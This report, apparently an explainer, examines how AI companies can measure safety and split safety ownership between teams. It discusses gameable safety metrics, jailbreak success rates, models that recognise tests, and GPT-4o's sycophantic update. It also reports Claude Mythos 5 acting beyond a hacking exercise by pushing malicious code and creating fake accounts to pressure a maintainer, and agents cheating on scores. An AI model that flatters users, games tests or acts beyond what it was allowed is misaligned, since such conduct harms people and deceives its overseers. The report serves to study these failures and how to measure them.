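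The attacks affected SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves, so most of the controls in the progress reports, which protect Microsoft's own network, couldn't have stopped them. Much of the SharePoint code was also years old. The incomplete patches are more troubling because Microsoft wrote them after it had made security part of everyone's review, and repairing flaws properly was one of its stated goals. But a few bad patches among thousands don't show whether Microsoft's patches have improved or worsened on average.

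The Cyber Safety Review Board was the most obvious outside body to assess whether Microsoft had improved, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025, before they could review the company again. Most of the public evidence of improvement therefore comes from Microsoft, which sells security products and has an incentive to present its record well.

Even a complete list of intrusions would be hard to interpret. Microsoft introduced the new rules after two serious intrusions close together, and a company that acts at its worst moment will often look better afterwards by chance. Microsoft also reports that attackers now use AI to find flaws and combine them faster than people can review code by hand, so the same number of intrusions in 2026 as in 2023 might mean that its defences had improved. Some intrusions also stay hidden for a long time. In 2023 the hackers were inside some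 mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they may have had the key for much longer.

It is hard to tell because, as with Boeing's bonus formula, there is no comparison group. Microsoft introduced the Security Core Priority to the whole company in the same year as the executives' bonuses, the new officers and a large engineering programme.

Microsoft may still learn something from the engineering programme, because teams joined it in "waves" in 2024. The company could check whether each team had fewer flaws, or fixed them faster, soon after joining. This would help to show whether the programme worked, but couldn't isolate the effect of the reviews.

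### Can employees write their way to a good review?

Although Hogan's memo described the Security Core Priority as "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", employees can fairly easily inflate written accounts of their own contributions. Suppose one engineer in Azure spends two months removing a login method that attackers could exploit, and describes it in one line. Another completes three courses, attends the security meetings, approves 40 routine updates and fills a page. A manager who knows the code will see which of them did more, but one who is busy with twelve reviews and a launch may not.

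This can happen even when everyone reports truthfully. Larch's head of post-training could truthfully write that they had added 2,000 borderline examples to the training data, whether the rate of harmful answers ended up at 4% or 1.5%. Employees also help set their own priority, so a cautious one can choose something they already planned to do.

A written account has an advantage over a count of known flaws because it can reward people for finding flaws. Harris could have claimed credit for his discovery in a review like this. The product manager who turned him down would also have had to fill in a line about security. But it's hard to believe a weak answer on a review form would have outweighed a multibillion-dollar contract, especially if the manager's own boss wanted the contract.

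Microsoft could make the reviews harder to game by having its deputy security officers check a random sample of them against repair records. Warfield complained that fixing security bugs never got anyone promoted, and Microsoft could also check its promotion records to see whether that has changed since 2024.

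## Can AI safety be measured well enough to be a team's target?

Microsoft reports how many employees it trained and how many accounts it protected, partly because nobody can count the break-ins that didn't happen. By contrast, an AI company can put 1,000 harmful requests to a model before release and count how many it answers. Several such measures are good enough to judge a team by, provided the team can't train the model on the test and a second measure gets worse when the team cuts corners. They cover only the dangers somebody has thought to test for.

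### Seven candidates

Capability and safety teams could share any of the following metrics, and each can improve without the model becoming safer.

| Metric | What it captures | How to improve it without more safety | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate | How often the model answers harmful requests | Train on near-copies of the test, or choose a lenient grader | Moderate, but grading errors matter a lot at low rates |
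| Needless refusals | How often it refuses harmless requests | Answer everything, including harmful requests | Moderate |
| Resistance to misuse | How often attackers get past the safeguards | Block only the tricks in the test | High, because it depends on the attackers' skill and patience |
| Honesty tests | Whether the model says things it believes are false | Train it to give evasive answers | Moderate, but its beliefs are hard to establish |
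| Incident count | Harm and near misses that have happened | Search less, or classify incidents as minor | High, because serious incidents are rare |
| Time to fix | How fast the company repairs known problems | Start the clock late, or leave hard problems open | High when there are few problems |
| Required tests finished before release | Whether the company did the checks it planned | Shorten the list, or rush the tests | Almost none |

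Researchers often report test results without a margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The harmful-answer rate is the most direct of the seven, but there are often thousands of answers to judge, so another AI model often does the grading. Suppose this grader misses one harmful answer in ten and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. If Larch gives 40 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, the grader catches 36 and adds about 19 false alarms, so the company measures a rate of 5.5% instead of the true 4%. The careful fix lowers the true rate to 1.5%, but the measured rate is 3.3%, still above the 2% limit, and most of the answers the grader flags are now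 false alarms. The capability team can fairly argue for changing the grader, but it will also be strongly tempted to make it too lenient.

Tests with the same purpose can also disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of refusal often produced almost unrelated rankings, and in some pairs, models that ranked higher on one test tended to rank lower on the other. Among refusal, reasoning and comprehension tests, a shared scoring method, such as an AI grader, predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Refusal may be several different tendencies, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. But a company that picks its test after seeing the scores can probably find a flattering one, so it should choose the test before training begins.

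A test that counts only one kind of mistake has a cheap solution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 53% of them are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

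F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

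A team can lower its model's harmful-answer rate by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such link among their 21 models, so the pattern probably depends on the models and tests a study uses. Either way, reporting needless refusals alongside the harmful-answer rate shows whether a team has made its model refuse too broadly.

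### Resistance to misuse, and honesty

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a character. The success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who gets 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A team could therefore report 1% or 63% for the same model. A fair comparison between two versions of Larch needs the same attackers, the same number of tries and some tricks that the team hasn't seen.

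Some evidence suggests that different tests of misuse measure a common tendency. Wang and colleagues compared 19 models' scores on a jailbreak test and on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, although the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97.

AgentHarm has a weakness as a KPI, though. The small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on it, but was also the worst at identifying harmless records in R-Judge, labelling 96% of them unsafe. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't finish the harmful tasks. If so, a capability team that made it more competent would lower its safety score even if it attempted no more harmful tasks than before.

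An honesty test has to separate lying from being wrong, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced one designed to do this. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), testers first find out what the model believes, then check whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. In some of the more than 1,500 examples, the instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user a false story. With that many examples, the standard deviation of the score due to chance is at most about 1.3 percentage points. But if evasive answers don't count as lies, a team can raise the score by training the model to dodge awkward questions. It could also train the model to sound unsure about everything, so that nothing it says later contradicts a stated belief.

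### Counting incidents

Incidents are real events, but as with security flaws, the number found depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

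Anthropic's count rose by a third because the company looked harder. A bonus for a low count would have discouraged looking harder. A low count can also falsely reassure executives, as the low injury rate did at Texas City.

Incident counts also depend on luck. A company that averages four serious incidents a year will still have two or fewer in about one year out of four. A drop from four to two therefore isn't good evidence that anything has improved.

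### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve without anybody working on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how often this can happen. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They first built a capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, found the single weighted combination of these benchmarks along which models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then compared each model's capability score with its result on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

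ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. A correlation of 100% means the two tests put the models in the same order. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation hardly differs from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

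| Safety benchmark (higher scores are safer) | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair decisions about people | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
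| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

"Safetywashing" (2024) concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined, including TruthfulQA, were closely correlated with general capability. If a company made TruthfulQA its shared safety KPI, the capability team could meet the target by training a larger model, which it was going to do anyway.

How closely a safety metric tracks capability sometimes depends more on its formula than on its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had only a 20% correlation. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but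 the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. A team judged on the Brier score would therefore get credit for improving accuracy even if calibration stayed the same.

A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. But a KPI is supposed to change what capability staff do, and a test that already improves with capability wouldn't. The negative correlations are more promising. Sycophancy got worse as capability rose in these models, so a capability team with a sycophancy target would have had to change what it was doing. The WMDP figure is less useful, since any model that learns more biology will tend to do worse on that test.

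These numbers describe models that are now very old, such as Llama-2 and Mixtral, and the correlations can change, but later work supports the general idea. In 2025, Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on the MASK test but not more honest. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

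The correlations are noisy when a study has few models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between one R-Judge measure and general knowledge in their first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. A company that wants to know whether a proposed KPI merely follows capability would need to check it on several dozen models, because its own last four are too few.

### The GPT-4o update

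In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of launching it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

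Before the launch, the update's standard test results generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their concerns were mainly about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

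The A/B test was likely to miss the problem because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings.

A shared safety KPI probably wouldn't have helped. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests of hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. Both teams could have met every safety target and still shipped the update. The update would also have scored well on the share of required tests finished before release, because a sycophancy test wasn't required.

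A time-to-fix metric is just as hard to apply to this episode. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's instructions late that night, and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The repair took about four days measured from launch, about two measured from when the company recognised the problem, and only hours if the new instructions count as the fix. A team that chooses the definition can therefore choose how fast its repair appears. Measuring from launch is the hardest to manipulate, and it also rewards people for noticing problems early.

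OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results are good. This is the company's own account, from a week after the launch, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of whether OpenAI has kept these promises.

### Keeping the test apart from the target

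A held-out evaluation guards against Larch's cosmetic fix. The company can still tell the capability team what it wants to reduce, such as models helping with scams, as long as the test requests stay secret.

The best recent demonstration used AI agents in place of a capability team. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. A further benchmark was kept secret and left out of the agents' instructions. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

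The scoring was also harder to game than a plain average. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Larch avoids giving a harmful answer to 96% of harmful requests. The careful fix raises this to 98.5%, closing 62.5% of the 4-point gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's capabilities, and another AI checked the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts.

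A held-out test becomes less reliable the more often a team uses it. Suppose Larch's true harmful-answer rate is 2.5% and the limit is 2%. On a test of 1,000 secret requests, Larch has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. If the team can make trivial changes and try again with new requests, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 63%. The company could limit the number of attempts or require a lower rate on each retry.

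Choosing a version and judging it also require separate tests, because the version that scores best on the first test is likely to have been helped by luck. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the winner with Petri, a tool that runs conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping a test secret prevents people from tuning a model to it, but the model may still recognize that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 and found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to do so.

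This could make a KPI show progress that hasn't happened. Suppose Larch answers 4% of harmful requests in real use but recognises half of the test requests and refuses all of those. The company will measure 2%, and Larch will pass. If the next version recognises three-quarters of them, the company will measure 1% and may pay everyone a bonus, although users are no safer.

Such results can be hard to interpret, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

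In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

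UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. They might therefore have attacked less because they were better trained or because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

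Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Mythos 5's belief that its targets were fake may have made it more willing to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. A good result is less trustworthy if the model suspected a test. A company could report Larch's harmful-answer rate together with how often Larch mentions being tested, but it shouldn't set a target for the second number, because a team could easily train the model to stop mentioning tests.

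### Ten measurable failures and one open question

On all ten failures, the automated researchers' top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the automated researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

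The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Most of the models were also small. Still, the study shows that people or machines can make real progress towards a numerical safety target if the target is hard enough to game.

Two months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief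 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

These results are compatible because the groups had different tasks. The agents worked on failures that already had benchmarks, so they could measure whether a method helped. METR was assessing a claim about failures that nobody has found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that claim with arguments based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the company trained its current models, and its tests of them. According to the report, each argument makes hidden, severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely". The strength of the combined case depends on how independent the arguments are, which no benchmark can settle. If four independent arguments each halved the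 odds, the odds would fall to a sixteenth of their starting value, but they might fall to only slightly less than half if all four arguments relied on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would eventually give itself away.

A numerical threshold doesn't remove the need for judgement either. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

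Handing this kind of work to AI agents and giving them a score to raise could make it worse. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that the scores often failed to capture what the task was meant to achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce catastrophically misleading evidence of safety even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Human teams with a KPI for "risk ruled out" would face much the same temptation to cheat.

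### What belongs in a performance review

A numerical KPI suits work on a known failure that happens often enough to count and doesn't go away on its own as models become more capable. Larch's harmful-answer rate qualifies, as long as the company reports it alongside the rate of needless refusals and keeps rare catastrophic dangers separate from common ones. Sycophancy and resistance to known kinds of attack also qualify, and so does honesty if the company counts evasive answers separately. In each case the team should know the target but not see the test, which affects who should run the tests.

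The time taken to fix a problem can serve as a KPI if it is measured from launch and unfixed problems are counted too. Finishing the required tests works better as a condition of release than as a KPI, because a team that finishes 95% of them may have skipped the most important one. Incident counts should go to leadership but not affect bonuses, so that nobody loses money by finding another incident.

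People whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome need to search for new kinds of failure, decide whether the existing tests are adequate, and judge whether a model is safe overall. They also need to make decisions like the one OpenAI faced when its testers felt that something was off. A company could still learn whose judgement to trust by asking testers to write down their doubts before every launch, with a rough probability that the model will need a rollback, and comparing these with what happens. The record would have to include false alarms, because otherwise a tester could seem perceptive by objecting to every launch.

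## Which parts of safety ownership can be shared, and which must stay separate?

The case for sharing ownership is much stronger for fixing a model than for finding what is wrong with it. A stake in Larch's harmful-answer rate gives capability researchers a reason to retrain the model. Testers, however, have a reason to search less thoroughly if they have a stake in when Larch launches. Economists have a simple model of this conflict of interest, which has also arisen at NASA and several banks.

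### Why one person searches badly for both sides

A court hears one lawyer for each side. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that this can cost less than using a single neutral investigator, because it is hard to pay one person to look for two kinds of evidence that cancel each other out. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out a compact version of the model and extends it.

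For an AI version, imagine that executives can release a model called Larch to everyone, hold it back, or release it to a few trusted customers. Evidence that Larch would do a lot of good favours releasing it to everyone, and evidence of danger favours holding it back. If they have both kinds of evidence, or neither, the limited release is best. Looking for either kind takes an investigator $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The executives can see the evidence but can't write a contract that pays for it, so any bonus has to depend on what they decide.

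With two investigators, each gets a bonus if the decision goes their way, which happens 24% of the time, when they find evidence (40%) and the other doesn't (60%). A bonus of about $41,700 is just enough to make the work worthwhile, and the company pays $20,000 on average for both searches.

One investigator working for both sides would earn the bonus whenever the executives choose either the full release or holding Larch back. With a bonus of $41,700, the investigator would do only one of the searches. One search brings in about $16,700 on average and costs $10,000. Doing both costs $20,000 and brings in only $20,000 on average, because the investigator gets no bonus if both searches find something and the discoveries cancel out.

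In general, if each search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the investigator will do both only if the bonus w satisfies

2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K

which means that w must be at least K / (x(1 − 2x)). At 40%, this is $125,000. The company then pays $60,000 on average, three times as much as with two investigators.

| Chance that each search succeeds | Average pay, two investigators | Average pay, one investigator |
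|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $22,500 |
| 30% | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% or more | $20,000 | No bonus is large enough |

Combining the jobs does little harm when searches rarely find anything, because the two findings seldom conflict. The case for separating them gets stronger as the tests improve.

Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, also considers contracts that pay for the information itself, and still finds partisan investigators cheaper to hire than impartial ones. Other assumptions are harder to accept for AI. Investigators in this version can't forge or hide evidence, whereas a safety team that runs its own tests can quietly leave out a test with an awkward result. The investigators also work only for money, and the executives have no preference between the options until they see the evidence, whereas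 Larch's executives would like to launch.

Timing causes another problem when both teams search at once. In Beniers and colleagues' model, each team has two rounds to search for evidence. If the capability team finds strong evidence of benefits in the first round, the safety team can at best move the decision back to the small release. It will stop searching unless the company rewards that outcome, but then it might earn the reward without searching. With an 80% chance that each kind of evidence exists, and a 50% chance of finding it in any round, the company must pay each team about $14,000 more than its effort costs. If one team finishes before the other starts, the excess falls to about $2,000, because the company can set the second team's reward after seeing what the first has found. The search then takes four rounds instead of two.

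This is a decent argument for a release review in which the capability team presents its case and the testers then respond. That order would work badly for a whole project, because nobody would look for harm until it was too late for a careful fix.

### Giving the safety team a launch goal

If both teams had the same two goals, a safe model and an on-time launch, the safety team would have the single investigator's problem. Suppose each tester gets $10,000 for an on-time launch and $10,000 for finding a serious flaw before users do. A tester who finds a flaw that delays the launch gains one bonus but loses the other. Since searching for flaws takes effort, a tester who cares only about the money won't do it.

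This applies mostly to late searches. A tester who finds the flaw five months before launch can collect both bonuses, because the capability team has time to fix it. So a launch goal might encourage safety staff to start early, which is a point in its favour. But it discourages them from looking for flaws in the last few weeks, when the model is closest to the one people will use.

A capability lead judged on both Larch's coding score and its harmful-answer rate also has conflicting goals, and would be a poor person to ask for evidence of danger. That does less harm, because the company needs the lead to fix the model, and someone else can look for the flaws. Corts argued for judging two workers on the same score in this kind of productive work. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument is about information, so a company can follow both.

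A company shouldn't copy that contract literally, though, because it would pay the safety team when executives hold a model back. A team that can shape its own evidence would then have an incentive to find reasons for delay. A fixed salary is safer when the team's members would look for flaws without a bonus.

### NASA's dependent safety staff

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

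Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The manager who chaired the team overseeing the flight was also due to help manage the next launch, and a finding that foam was dangerous could have delayed that launch. A piece of foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank in October 2002. The shuttle programme chose not to classify that as an anomaly, a label that would have called for a more serious response.

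NASA had plenty of safety staff, but those who worked on the shuttle depended on the shuttle programme for funding. They lacked the resources to do detailed analyses of their own. According to the Board, they could approve the programme's work or argue against it in meetings where the other side nearly always knew more. One safety manager held four roles across the programme, a space centre and headquarters. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended a more independent safety organisation. NASA had created a headquarters safety office, but it had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

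The Board wanted a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Of the four jobs of ownership, the shuttle programme would keep the job of fixing problems but lose much of the measuring, along with the power to excuse a failed standard.

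NASA set up an independent engineering and safety centre in 2003. In 2005 it added a system of technical authorities, which it soon redesigned. In June 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

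The new independence achieved something even though the launch went ahead. Two senior people had put their objection on record, and everybody knew who had overruled them. In 2003 the engineers' worries had barely reached anyone who could act on them.

The later safety record is too short to show whether the risk fell. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. If the risk had stayed at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%.

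### How banks pay the people who say no

Banks face the same conflict, because a trader's bonus grows with the size of a bet that a risk officer may have to stop. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, adopted principles for bankers' pay. One is that the pay of risk and financial control staff shouldn't depend on the business areas they oversee. Another is that pay should reflect the risks an employee takes.

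Together these make an asymmetrical arrangement, in which business staff take on risk goals but risk staff don't take on sales goals. A trader who cares a little about risk will trade more carefully, but a risk officer who cares a little about sales will approve more trades, so a bank that wants less risk should give both goals only to its business staff. An AI company could do the same by judging capability staff partly on safety without judging testers on launches.

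JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of about $6.2 billion in 2012 show what can happen when the people taking a risk have too much influence over the number used to limit it. An analyst in the investment unit responsible for the losses had developed a new model for estimating how much the unit could lose in a day. US Senate investigators reported in 2013 that when the bank adopted this model in January 2012, the estimate fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The unit also had its own risk staff, but it broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in four months.

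Some evidence from banking suggests that stronger control staff help. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) rated large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with higher ratings before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. These are correlations, and a cautious bank will probably have both a powerful risk officer and fewer reckless loans.

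*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) comes closer to showing a cause. A bank regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. When officers expected to hand a borrower over, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting a problem hurt an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. An AI company could similarly rotate the testers assigned to each capability team.

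The Financial Stability Board also wanted banks to spread a large part of senior staff's bonuses over at least three years, and to cancel or take back some of it if results turned bad. Delaying bonuses suits harms that take time to appear, such as those from a model that seems safe at launch. But it can also weaken the incentive. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) tested different bonuses on Indian loan officers. Rewards for good lending made the officers screen applicants more carefully, but the effect was weaker when payment was delayed.

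Companies can also respond to the threat of losing pay by switching to a different kind of manipulation. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied firms that had voluntarily adopted rules for taking back executives' pay after accounting errors. The firms did less of the accounting manipulation that might trigger the rule, but they raised profits more in ways it didn't cover, such as cutting research spending.

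### Britain's named managers

A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top British bankers had avoided blame for failures by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, a British bank has had to write down which senior manager is responsible for what. If something goes wrong, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

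The case most like an AI launch is that of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The switch left many people unable to use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly. The regulator knew whom to examine, but the fine came five years after the switch, and an AI researcher might have changed employers by then.

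In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms that responded said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have good reason to tell their regulator this. The regime also covered all the large banks at once, so there is no comparison group, as with Microsoft's security reviews.

A bank can't satisfy the rule by naming a junior employee, because the regime covers senior managers and regulators have to approve them. An AI company would need a similar safeguard to keep its accountable owner from becoming a scapegoat.

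### What AI companies have to do

Jonas Schuett's three-lines proposal, which makes research and product leads responsible for the risks of what they build, is fairly close to the model banks use. He argued that it could reveal risks nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. The proposal is clearer about who should manage a risk than about pay, so a second-line team could still receive a bonus for launches unless someone ruled it out.

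Most developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, already separate the staff who assess dangerous abilities from the staff who build the models, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum also describes separating assessors from the final decision-makers, so that the assessors can judge a model without direct pressure from the project. The decision-makers can typically stop a launch and are formally responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The Forum warns that spreading responsibility across teams can leave nobody accountable. Some developers also have reviewers check the assessors' methods, or write down the scoring rules before the test. But the Forum presents much of this as something companies "may choose" to do.

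The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A head of research or product can own a risk, but the executive who supports and monitors the work must not also be responsible for research or product development. Under that wording, OpenAI couldn't give the monitoring role to Mia Glaese, who has run both research and safety since the July merger.

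Signatories also commit to giving the staff who assess and reduce these risks enough independence, and to setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. This is close to the bankers' principle but much vaguer. A company could tie a tenth of its researchers' bonuses to safety, or none, and argue that it had complied. The code doesn't require a shared KPI or forbid one for capability staff, but a launch bonus for testers would be hard to reconcile with it.

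California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies decide how to divide safety work. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that ensures staff follow the plan, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing such risks. A capability researcher who formally shares that responsibility might therefore gain protection that other researchers lack, which is a modest argument for including the responsibility in more people's jobs.

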